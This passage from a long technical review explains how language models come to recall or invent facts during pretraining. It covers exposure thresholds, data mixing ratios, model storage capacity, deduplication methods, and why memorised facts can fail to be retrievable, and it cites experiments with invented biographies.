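Learning facts also led the model to make up answers about people who weren't in its training data. It began giving these confident wrong answers as soon as it began to answer correctly about people who were in the data. Before that, its guesses about unseen people had matched how often each answer occurred overall, which is the best it could do without information about them. The model was less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data, so its confidence provided some signal of which facts it hadn't learned. But more exposures to the people in the training data didn't stop it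 from giving confident wrong answers about unseen people.

### Changing the data of a real model

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, used OLMo 2, a later family of open models, to test how much of this carries over to natural text. They identified facts that a model first got right at a particular point early in pretraining and kept getting right later. They went back to the last version saved before that point, replaced some of the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training. The model had to pick the right answer from a list of candidates.

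Removing documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer made the model less accurate, but it still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always chose the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either one, which required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Text that mentions only the subject or only the answer may therefore help a model learn the connection between them, although removing so much text could also have had other effects.

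In the opposite test, the researchers took relevant documents from the next stretch of training and showed them to the model earlier. This raised accuracy on the facts in those documents, but not to 100%, even though the original model had answered all of them correctly by the end of that next stretch. Results also varied when Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same training on identical data. They attribute this variation to small differences in how the work is spread across processors. Such differences may affect whether the model correctly recalls a fact it has only just begun to learn.

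In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) used a program to control how often a model saw a set of invented facts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, the program measured the probability the model gave to the facts and adjusted how often texts about them appeared next. These texts made up only about 0.01% of the training data. By the end, the probability was 0.05, short of the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. A program can therefore keep a fact's probability close to a target, but this doesn't guarantee that the model can answer questions about the fact.

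The same training run also included test questions with their correct answers. The model's accuracy rose by about one percentage point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on questions that appeared 144 times. If the copies were evenly spread, the model saw each question in the first group about once every 50 billion tokens and each question in the second about once every 1.5 billion. The difference fits the idea of a learnability threshold, although memorising the answer to a test question is easier than learning a fact from ordinary prose.

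### How much one exposure leaves behind

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a single exposure in a real training stage in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the 50-billion-token annealing stage of OLMo 2 1B and inserted thousands of documents that the model had not seen before. Each was chosen by coin flip from a pair of documents similar in length, source and difficulty. They compared the resulting model with the original, which the Allen Institute had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

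One exposure raised the average log-probability of a document's tokens by 0.022 more than its partner's, making each token about 2% more probable. Training on other papers had a larger effect. arXiv papers that the team never inserted gained 0.042, while inserted papers gained 0.023 more than their partners. Much of what a model gains from a document may therefore be familiarity with its subject and style rather than its particular contents.

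For papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. This supports the assumption in the Tromsø example that gains add up, at least over 50 billion tokens. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their highest measured gain by the end. Even so, the timing of a document's insertion made little difference to its final gain. A likely reason is that early exposures have a stronger effect because the learning rate is higher, but also have more time to fade.

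Banaei and colleagues measured the probability of whole documents, not recall of the facts in them. A document can become more probable because the model has learned its phrasing. Even if the model gives a person's correct birthplace a slightly higher probability than before, it may still give another city a higher one.

### Why no single number works

The learnability threshold applies to the gap between a fact's appearances rather than to their total number. With a threshold of 87 billion tokens, a fact would need about 17 evenly spaced exposures to stay within the threshold in a run of 1.5 trillion tokens, and about 68 in a run as long as Olmo 3's first stage, which used up to 5.9 trillion. If a developer lengthens a run by adding text on other subjects, the gaps between a rare fact's appearances can grow past the threshold even though the corpus states the fact the same number of times.

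The number of exposures a model needs to recall a fact varies with model size, batch size and learning rate, which developers choose differently. It probably also depends on what else the model has to learn, since its capacity is limited and it may learn almost nothing from a source that makes up too small a share of the training data. A fact that resembles many others may also need more exposures than an unusual one, because similar facts can overshadow it.

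The number of exposures needed also depends on what counts as recall. One exposure is enough to slightly raise the probability that the model assigns to the fact. Choosing the right city from a list takes more exposures, and writing it without any options usually takes more still. Models can store facts that they fail to give in an answer, so a count based on correct answers may overstate how many exposures storage takes.

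## How much weight must reliable sources have to make a difference?

Developers can expose a model to a fact more often by raising the mixing ratio of the sources that state it, such as encyclopedias and textbooks. Whether this helps depends on how much the model can store and how much of that capacity other text takes up.

### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured in bits how much a model stores. Picking one birthplace out of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A model has stored all 7.6 bits if it gives the right city a probability of 1, and none if it gives every city a probability of 1/200. The researchers trained models with up to half a billion weights only on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together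 amount to 47.6 bits.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored up to about 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored up to about 1 bit per weight. The number and width of the layers made little difference.

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 70 million weights can store 140 million bits. Each person takes up 47.6 bits plus about 6 for the name, so the model has room for about 2.6 million people, or about half as many with only 100 exposures per fact. At the same rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. This comparison is rough because it assumes that some 20 billion words of prose hold less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

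The model's architecture matters more for rarer facts. When models saw each fact 1,000 times, designs based on the GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral model families stored about the same amount. At 100 times, the GPT-2 design stored up to 1.3 times as much as the other two. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the gap to gated layers, which are harder to train. Compressing a model after training can also reduce its capacity to store facts. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity by more than half.

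In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences and arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They counted any information about the training data, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and the facts attached to them, so the two figures need not agree. Neither experiment shows how much capacity a model has left for facts when it also learns from ordinary web text.

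### A threshold for the mixing ratio

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by mixing invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a large set of web pages selected for educational value. They trained models from Pythia, an open family that comes in many sizes. Each biography stated five facts in varied wordings. To test a fact, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly the right words. These sentences came from the training templates, so the test measures whether facts are encoded, not whether they are extractable.

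These results are from a model with 70 million parameters, trained for 32 billion tokens on a mixture containing 320,000 biographies. The last column is an estimate that assumes about 100 tokens per biography.

| Mixing ratio of biographies | Facts completed correctly | Tokens between appearances of one biography |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% | 160 million |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 128 million |
| 0.30 | 7.3% | 107 million |
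| 0.35 | 27.5% | 91 million |
| 0.40 | 40.4% | 80 million |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | 71 million |

Random guessing would give 0.4%, so the model learned almost nothing up to a ratio of 0.25. The pattern held across three runs with different random seeds. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, showed a sharper change, from near zero at a ratio of 0.3 to about 80% at 0.4. Gu and colleagues also found thresholds in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights, although those runs used only 1 to 2 billion tokens and at most 20,000 biographies.

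The smallest of these models had enough capacity to store the biographies. By the same method of counting, 320,000 biographies contain about 17 million bits, an eighth of what 70 million weights can hold. More exposures did not help. The researchers extended the run with a ratio of 0.2 until it reached 512 billion tokens and each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had reached full capacity after 1,000 exposures, though their corpus contained only biographies.

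Just above the threshold, a model can learn the biographies but needs far more training. As the ratio fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to one over the ratio. Below 0.4, they grew much faster. At 0.25, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times the steps predicted by a power law fitted to the higher ratios.

A 410-million-weight model trained without any biographies never completed these sentences correctly. When biographies were included at ratios of 0.1 to 0.3, the model's accuracy was close to that of a random guess from the relevant list of cities, universities or employers. It had apparently learned which answers fit each sentence, but not which person they belonged to, so it would complete more than 99% of the sentences with plausible falsehoods. Giving a source too little weight may therefore make a model's answers more plausible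 without making them much more accurate.

### Why a model leaves out facts it has room for

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold with the knapsack problem, in which someone packing a bag of limited size chooses the items with the most value for their size. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mixture, so an ideal learner would use each unit of capacity for whatever lowers that loss most.

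A language model gets diminishing returns from devoting more capacity to web text. The first units of capacity store grammar and common phrases, which help on nearly every page, and later units store increasingly rare patterns. Returns are constant for random facts that appear equally often, because a bit about one person is as useful as a bit about another.

Suppose the first unit of model capacity used for web text lowers the loss by 100 points, the second by 50, the third by 33, and the nth by 100/n. Storing all the biographies takes 4 units, and each of those units lowers the loss by the same amount, which is roughly proportional to the biographies' share of the training data.

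| Model's capacity | Points saved per unit of biographies | Units spent on web text | Units spent on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

With 10 units of capacity, even the last unit of web text saves 10 points, so the model stores no biographies, which save only 8 points each. Doubling the mixing ratio raises their value to 16 points, more than the seventh unit of web text would save, so the model stores them all. A model with 16 units stores them at the original ratio because it runs out of web patterns worth more than 8 points. Longer training changes none of these values, since they depend on the biographies' share of the text rather than on how often the model has trained on them.

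This argument treats a trained model as an optimal learner, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that the web text contains none of the same facts, although many of Wikipedia's facts also appear elsewhere online. The idea that facts compete with general patterns has some independent support. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites work in which models with limited capacity learned rules in preference to facts, while larger models used more of their capacity to store facts.

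### How the threshold changes with model size

The critical mixing ratio is the one at which a bit of biography saves as much as the next bit of web text. The saving from a bit of biography is proportional to r·p, where r is the mixing ratio and p is how often a given fact appears within its source. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as M^(−α), the saving from one more bit of web text is proportional to M^(−α−1). Setting the two equal gives

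critical mixing ratio ∝ 1 / (p · M^(α+1))

If a source contains twice as many equally common facts, each fact appears half as often in it, so the source needs twice the mixing ratio. A larger model needs a lower mixing ratio for the same source.

Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies that together made up only 1% of the mixture, with some appearing far more often than others. For each model size, they found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, close to the exponent of 1.28 that the theory predicts. By that trend, a model with ten times as many weights can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

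A model with 7 billion weights could then learn facts roughly 200 times rarer than a model with 70 million could. If a biography must appear every 71 to 107 million tokens for the small model to learn it, as in the first table, it would have to appear every 14 to 21 billion tokens for the large one. Chang and colleagues estimated a threshold of 87 billion tokens for a model of that size, based on how quickly it forgot new facts. Both figures are long extrapolations, so a fourfold gap is not surprising. Forgetting between exposures can also produce a threshold, so competition for capacity may not be the only cause.

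The same relationship appears in finished models. On PopQA, Gu and colleagues found the popularity above which a model answers 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell as model size grew, following a straight line on logarithmic scales. The slope varied between families, and the trend is too loose to be very informative about a single model. The researchers fitted a line to 30 models and used it to estimate that GPT-4 has 514 billion weights, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

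### Fewer facts, or shorter statements of them

If each fact in a source appears too rarely, a developer can discard some of the facts so that the rest appear more often at the same mixing ratio. At a ratio of 0.2, the 410-million-weight model correctly completed 0.4% of the facts in the 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56.25% of the biographies at the same ratio, the model correctly completed 40% of the facts in the original set. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was only about 1%.

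Learning the biographies slightly reduced the model's general ability. Its average score on five general tests was 1.1 percentage points lower than a model trained without biographies. The gap was 0.6 points when it trained on the full set at the same ratio. Its loss on web text also rose by 0.02, as the knapsack argument predicts if the biographies take capacity away from the web. But the loss rose just as much in the run that kept 62.5% and learned almost nothing, which the argument does not explain. Most of these results come from single runs.

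Discarding facts helps only with the people who remain in the training data. The model has no information about the others, and this training doesn't teach it to say so when someone asks about them.

The other method keeps everyone but states each fact in fewer tokens. Gu and colleagues tested both methods on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles on about 275,000 people, each with ten paraphrases. They continued training a model with 410 million weights on a mixture in which this text made up 10% of the tokens. Keeping a random half of the people quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. For the compact version, they shortened each person's entry to a line with a name, a birth date and an occupation, and added these lines without changing the overall mixing ratio.

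When the compact lines were 10% as long as the original text, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned 4 times as many facts. At 30%, facts appeared about 3 times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. These multiples are large partly because the model learned slowly without the compact lines. General test scores fell from the starting model by about 1.8 points with the lines and 1.6 without them. A compact line covers only the facts that someone chose to extract. If Morvik's line gives her birth date and occupation, it doesn't help the model learn her birthplace.

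### Removing real sources from the corpus

Natural sources are less uniform than invented biographies, and developers rarely publish tests of a single source. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran one of the larger sets of such tests in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They sorted the 22 sources in the Pile, an open collection of training data, into nine groups. For each group, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on the data without that group. They fine-tuned each model on questions and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets.

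Removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the corpus, lowered the average score by 0.3. Removing books, about 7%, lowered it by 2.7, and removing Common Crawl, a broad collection of web pages that made up 27%, lowered it by 4.8. Even on questions based on Wikipedia, removing Wikipedia lowered scores less than removing books or Common Crawl. The web and books probably repeat many of the facts in Wikipedia, as Longpre and colleagues suggest for academic topics. Specialised sources can be harder to replace. Without PubMed, a database of medical research, scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8.

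These differences are uncertain because the team trained only one model for each condition. Removing Wikipedia also raised the score on one group of tests by 7.2, which is hard to explain except as noise or an accident of fine-tuning. Many of the datasets supply a passage that contains the answer, so they test reading as well as memory. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about closed-book accuracy, and it did not measure hallucination.

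In another comparison from the same project, Longpre and colleagues held the amount of text constant. They rated web pages with a classifier that looks for text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-rated 27% of the text raised the model's average score by 1.2, while removing the highest-rated 27% lowered it by 3.1. On Wikipedia-based questions, the score fell by 0.3 and 5.0 respectively. The text most like a reference work was clearly more useful than the text least like one, but the classifier measures resemblance, not accuracy.

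Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, measured hallucination using 8,770 questions on biomedicine, finance, science, education and general topics. GPT-4 split each answer into separate factual statements and judged which were false. Its judgements matched human annotators' more than 91% of the time in every field. The researchers conclude that specialised pretraining text, such as scientific papers, greatly reduces hallucination in its own field, while training on more tokens has only a marginal effect. They also found that models hallucinated more on rarer knowledge. However, as with FActScore, a model may score well partly because it says less.

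### Curated text at the end of training

If developers have only a limited amount of curated text, they can concentrate it in annealing. Blakeney, Paul and colleagues tested this in *Does your data spark joy?* (2024) with a model of 7 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens. For most of the run, 7% of the tokens came from small, high-quality sources such as Wikipedia, 22% from code and the rest from web text. For the last 20%, they dropped the less filtered web text and raised the high-quality sources and code to 35% each.

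| Share of training that used the curated mixture | MMLU | World knowledge | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.7 | 41.8 | 61.5 |
| 5% | 40.2 | 43.5 | 61.1 |
| 10% | 43.2 | 44.7 | 60.4 |
| 20% | 42.6 | 44.2 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 41.8 | 43.7 | 60.4 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and the other two columns each combine scores from several benchmarks. Of the three, world knowledge comes closest to measuring recall. It rose by about 3 points at best, then declined as the curated stage grew longer, although scores in mathematics and programming kept rising. Blakeney and colleagues recommend using the curated mixture for the last 10% to 20% of training, but they did not measure hallucination.

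The experiment also changed both how much high-quality data the model processed and when. By the end of the run with 20% curated training, the model had processed about 127 billion tokens from the high-quality sources, compared with 72 billion in the original run. The gain may come from the larger amount as well as from its position at the end. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to spread the same 127 billion tokens evenly over the run. Blakeney and colleagues acknowledge that some other fixed mixture might do equally well.

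The best weight for a source may depend on the stage of training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) describes training runs that resumed from three different points with extra weight on selected groups of examples. The most useful examples were those that the model was about to learn at that stage, so the best mixture changed as training went on. The experiment did not single out facts, but it is consistent with the idea that the best weight for a source can be higher late in a run than early.

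Recent work on mid-training tends to report large gains on general benchmarks, which may hide smaller gains in knowledge. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained a model that passes text through the same layers several times. The model was trained on 210 billion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of curated questions and answers. In the second stage, its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 35% to 83%, although the before and after tests used different formats. Its MMLU score rose by about nine points. Neither benchmark measures how many facts the model can recall without answer options, or how often it invents facts.

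Reasoning and recall can also respond differently to the same change. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that training a small model to match a larger model's predictions favored reasoning over recall. Even curated text does not always help. In a control experiment for *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025), a model with 3 billion weights trained on a further 40 billion tokens of selected educational and mathematical web text. This brought limited benefits and may have worsened results in some areas. More text of a similar kind may have added little because the model had already been pretrained extensively.

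### What extra weight costs

Training on more tokens from an encyclopedia leaves fewer for other sources. When Gu and colleagues raised the full set of 1.28 million biographies to a 0.3 share of the training mix, the 410-million-weight model's average score on general tests fell by 2.1 points, and it still learned almost none of the biographies. Experiments by Longpre and colleagues suggest that narrowing the corpus can do further harm, since removing broad web text hurt academic question answering more than removing the academic sources did.

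Reliable sources are also small. According to Gu and colleagues, Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 6 billion tokens, so one copy would be about 0.1% of a run as long as Olmo 3's first stage, and a 10% share would take about 100 copies. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models that saw the same wording 1,000 times stored less than models that saw the facts in varied wording, because they used some of their capacity on sentence structure. The loss was small, but those models had no other text to learn from.

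A large model may need less than 10% Wikipedia, despite the ratios from small models. By the trend that Gu and colleagues measured, a model with 32 billion weights could learn facts more than 1,000 times rarer than a model with 70 million could. Many Wikipedia facts also appear on other pages, so they are more frequent than Wikipedia's share suggests. This does not apply to Morvik's birthplace, which only a museum's website states.

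Thresholds also make tests of a mixture on small models less reliable. The Olmo 3 team used models with only 30 million weights to help choose its mixture. If a source of rare facts falls below the threshold at that size, adding more of it will appear useless, although a model a thousand times larger might learn from it. Blakeney and colleagues point out that small models score about as well as random guessing on hard tests such as MMLU, so differences in score between mixtures are mostly noise.

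Testing a source in a short run on a larger model avoids some of these problems but can introduce the opposite error. In Olmo 3's tests of individual sources, the source being tested supplied half of the tokens. A model may learn facts from a source at that ratio but none of them when the source makes up 1% of the final mixture. A more informative test would use the ratio planned for the real run and count wrong answers separately from refusals.

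## Does removing duplicates from the corpus reduce hallucination?

Websites copy one another, so a web corpus gives some text extra weight before a developer sets any mixing ratio. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence of design advice 61,036 times in C4, a widely used corpus of cleaned web pages. Deduplication, which removes such repeats before training, clearly makes models copy less training text word for word, but researchers have barely tested whether it makes them state fewer falsehoods.

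### How to find a duplicate

To find exact repeats, Lee and colleagues join all the documents into one long string and build a suffix array, a list of every position in the string, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the string "banana", the sorted texts are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts repeats next to each other. For example, "ana" and "anana" are neighbours that both start with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in "banana". A single pass through the list finds every repeat without comparing each document with every other. If two documents share at least 50 tokens in a row, the program deletes the shared passage from one of them.

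Many copies differ by a few words, and MinHash is the usual way to find these. For example, the sentence "Edda Morvik was born in Tromsø in 1871" and a second version with Bergen in place of Tromsø each contain seven pairs of neighbouring words. They share five pairs and have nine distinct pairs in total, so their overlap, known as the Jaccard index, is 5/9, or 0.56.

Calculating this for every two pages on the web would take far too long. Instead, the program uses a hash function to turn each word pair into an arbitrary number and keeps only the lowest number for each sentence. Each of the nine pairs is equally likely to have the lowest number overall. The two sentences get the same lowest number only if that pair is one of the five they share, so the probability of a match is 5/9. With many hash functions, the fraction of lowest numbers that match is a good estimate of the overlap.

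*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web corpus in many languages, uses sequences of five words and 14 groups of eight hash functions. In the standard version of the method, two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. For an overlap of J, this has a probability of

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

which is 12% at an overlap of 0.56, 92% at 0.80 and more than 99.9% at 0.93.

MinHash compares wording, so it can delete facts that appear nowhere else. Suppose the museum uses one template for all its botanists, and its 300-word pages differ only in the name and the birthplace. Any two pages would have an overlap of about 0.93, so the program would probably keep one page and delete the rest. Something like this happens in real corpora. Most of the near-duplicates Lee and colleagues saw in Wikipedia were automatically generated pages, such as sports results.

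Semantic deduplication looks for documents with similar meaning. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes one method, SemDeDup, which uses a language model to turn each document into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and finds pairs within each cluster whose similarity exceeds a threshold. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) combined SemDeDup with MinHash and removed about 80% of a collection of web text on manufacturing. An independent article about Morvik would share few five-word sequences with the museum's page, so MinHash would keep both, but SemDeDup might delete one if the threshold is loose enough.

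### What developers do now

Common Crawl publishes regular snapshots of web pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found that these snapshots overlap heavily, because the crawler often returns to pages that haven't changed.

Removing duplicates across all snapshots turned out to be a poor choice for FineWeb, an English corpus built from 96 snapshots of the web. When the developers applied MinHash to all the snapshots together, they lost up to 90% of the oldest ones, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately, and none of the lighter whole-crawl methods they tried improved on this. Whole-crawl deduplication may have done worse because any page still online years later has a copy in a newer snapshot, so the old snapshots are left with mostly short-lived pages. FineWeb therefore still contains many copies, and a page that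 stayed online for a decade may appear dozens of times.

Developers of more recent corpora remove duplicates thoroughly and then deliberately repeat some documents. The FineWeb2 team deduplicated all the text in each language together, then repeated documents based on how many duplicates each originally had. Deduplication generally improved the models, but the gains varied widely by language. Languages that gained little from deduplication still benefited from the added repetition.

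For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed 66% of their web documents as exact copies. They then ran MinHash on the remaining 12.7 billion, which removed another 24%, and kept the most recent version of each page. A final pass with a suffix array deleted repeated strings of 500 bytes and left 9.7 billion documents. After deduplication, the team added extra copies of the best-rated pages, so a page's weight in training depends more on its quality score and less on how many sites copied it.

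### Less copying is not fewer falsehoods

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights, one on the original C4 and two on deduplicated versions. Each model wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the training data, 1.9% of the tokens from the first model belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from C4. The share was 0.19% for the model trained on data deduplicated with MinHash and 0.14% for the one trained on data deduplicated by exact matching. Training also took less compute, since deduplication shrank the corpora they studied by up to 19%, and the models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well as the first model.

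In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the start of a training passage and checked whether they continued it exactly for 50 tokens. In the GPT-Neo models, the share of passages completed rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. The team also tested the three models from Lee and colleagues and found that, for passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original C4, exact deduplication cut the share completed from 3.6% to 1.2%. It helped for passages with up to about 100 copies but not for those with more. Carlini and colleagues suspect that any method fast enough for a large corpus misses some duplicates. A passage with hundreds of copies probably also exists in many slightly altered versions.

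These experiments measured copying, and a copied sentence may well be true. In one example from Carlini and colleagues, a model with 6 billion weights completed a quotation about new ideas exactly as it appeared in the training data, including the attribution to William James. A model with 2.7 billion weights made up a different ending and credited it to George Bernard Shaw. The smaller model did better by the copying measure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that closed-book question answering requires memorisation, and that they didn't investigate the negative effects of deduplication.

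Differentially private training goes much further than deduplication to prevent memorisation. It limits how much any one training example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that was pretrained this way. They asked it to write encyclopedia articles and scored the claims with FActScore. On science topics, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% and 51.9%. The noise makes it harder to learn anything, so this isn't a test of deduplication, but it is evidence that a method designed to reduce memorisation can increase the share of false statements.

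Ramesh and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned with this method often predicted text on a given topic better than ordinary ones but made more false claims. So the good prediction scores that Lee and colleagues reported for deduplicated data are weak evidence about hallucination.

### What repetition costs

Deduplication might still reduce hallucination indirectly, by freeing capacity that a model would otherwise use to memorise copies. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens for *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. Of these tokens, 90% appeared only once and the other 10% came from a small pool of repeated text. The pool did the most harm when it was repeated a moderate number of times. When it made up 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million weights predicted new text almost as badly as one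 with 340 million. A larger pool repeated fewer times did less harm, as did a smaller pool repeated many more times. They suspect that in the middle range the model can memorise the pool, but only by using much of its capacity.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found the same pattern when they matched the amount of training text to each model's size. For their largest model, with 344 million weights, the most harmful number of repeats was about 155. At that number, the model did only as well as one trained without repeats using 67% of the computing power. For a model with 34 million weights, the most harmful number was about 1,400, so larger models seem to suffer at fewer repeats.

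Repeating data a few times does much less harm. The survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, cites work in which training on a whole corpus up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the harm grows faster than the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models.

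All of these experiments measured how well models predict text. None shows that a model uses the freed capacity to store rare facts, although the knapsack argument makes this plausible.

### When repetition reduced hallucination

Miao and Kearns argue against removing every duplicate. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. After a director's name, such a model can choose any genre that followed that name in the data, so it may give one film the genre of another. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share stayed below the monofact rate, which Kalai and Vempala's bound allows because the models also became less well calibrated.

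Miao and Kearns then gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, and in some cases this halved the hallucination rate. The model became overconfident about the chosen examples and generated fewer uncertain combinations. When they gave extra weight to every example, the effect disappeared, because doubling all the counts leaves their proportions unchanged.

For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned four existing models, including Google's T5-Small, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Two-thirds of the way through training, they began repeating 5% of the biographies ten times. The share of false statements in T5-Small's free writing fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed roughly level, while in a run without the repetition it kept improving slowly.

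The result depended on the type of model. T5 models process the whole input before they write, while GPT-2 models work from left to right. In the two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8% to 10%, and late repetition increased it. Repetition at both stages didn't help any of the models. Since most current assistants also work from left to right, the 8% to 10% reduction is the better guide to them, though it comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

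Ramesh and colleagues reran the bigram experiment with combinations of a person, a food and a place. Hallucination fell only modestly, and it didn't fall steadily as they repeated more facts. They used just 200 training examples, so the difference from the original result may come from the smaller scale, but it suggests that the size of the effect varies a lot with the setup.

Miao and Kearns warn that a model may write about the repeated facts too often. They measured hallucination in free writing, where this alone would lower the share of false statements. A user who asks where Morvik was born would benefit only if her biography was among those repeated. Miao and Kearns expect repeating facts that appear only once to work better than repeating a random sample, but they haven't tested this.

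### Copies and restatements

Counting exposures to facts rather than copies of pages makes it easier to reconcile the cases for and against deduplication. A dozen copies of the museum's page give the model a dozen exposures to Morvik's birthplace, always in the same words. The model learns something from them, although Chang and colleagues found that gains from identical passages tend to fade faster than gains from paraphrases. But copying is a wasteful way to teach one fact, since every copy also repeats the rest of the page, and the extra copies provide no further evidence that the museum is right.

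A dozen independently written articles would give the model as many exposures to the fact, in different words, along with other information about Morvik. Exact matching and MinHash would keep nearly all of these articles while removing the copies. These methods should therefore do little harm to factual recall, except where many facts share a template. Semantic deduplication is riskier because it may remove the restatements too.

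The distinction between copies and restatements may matter less for more capable models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how training on a document and training on its translation would change a model's weights. In small models, the changes depended mostly on surface features such as the language. In more capable models, a document and its translation changed the weights more similarly than two unrelated documents did. Kazdan and colleagues regard this as a drawback, because the second document then teaches the model less that is new. It could help with rare facts, since the second document would reinforce what the model learned from the first, but this is a guess because the experiments didn't measure factual recall.

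To settle the question, researchers would have to vary duplication during pretraining and count the false answers. They could add invented facts to a web corpus, each a known number of times, some as identical copies and some as independent restatements. They would then train models on the raw corpus, a version deduplicated with MinHash and a semantically deduplicated version, using the same number of tokens and several random seeds for each. The test should count declined answers separately and include questions about people the corpus never mentions, because deduplication could change both which facts a model learns and how readily it answers when it hasn't learned the fact.

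## Why can a memorised fact be impossible to retrieve, and what does paraphrasing change?

A model may train on a dozen copies of the museum's page, learn to reproduce it word for word, and still fail to answer when asked where Edda Morvik was born. Her birthplace is then encoded but not extractable. Allen-Zhu and Li produced this failure under controlled conditions in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) and found that it depends heavily on how varied the training text is.

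### A test with invented biographies

The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography of six sentences. The facts always come in the order above, and the full name appears only at the start. A program picks the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates.

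The researchers trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch on these biographies alone, for about 540 passes. They then fine-tuned it on six questions about each person in half of the group, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half, counting only exact matches as correct. The model had been trained on both halves' biographies equally often, so it only had to answer familiar types of question about facts it had already memorised.

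By the end of pretraining, the model correctly predicted more than 99% of the tokens that state these facts when it had the preceding text. After fine-tuning, its mean accuracy on the second half was 9.7%. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name. The model got 33% of them right. A model with 682 million weights failed too, even after 1,350 passes.

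The researchers then used more versions of each person's biography but kept the length of training the same, so training still included about 540 exposures to each person, spread across those versions.

| Text for each person | Mean accuracy on the untrained half |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
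| One wording, five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

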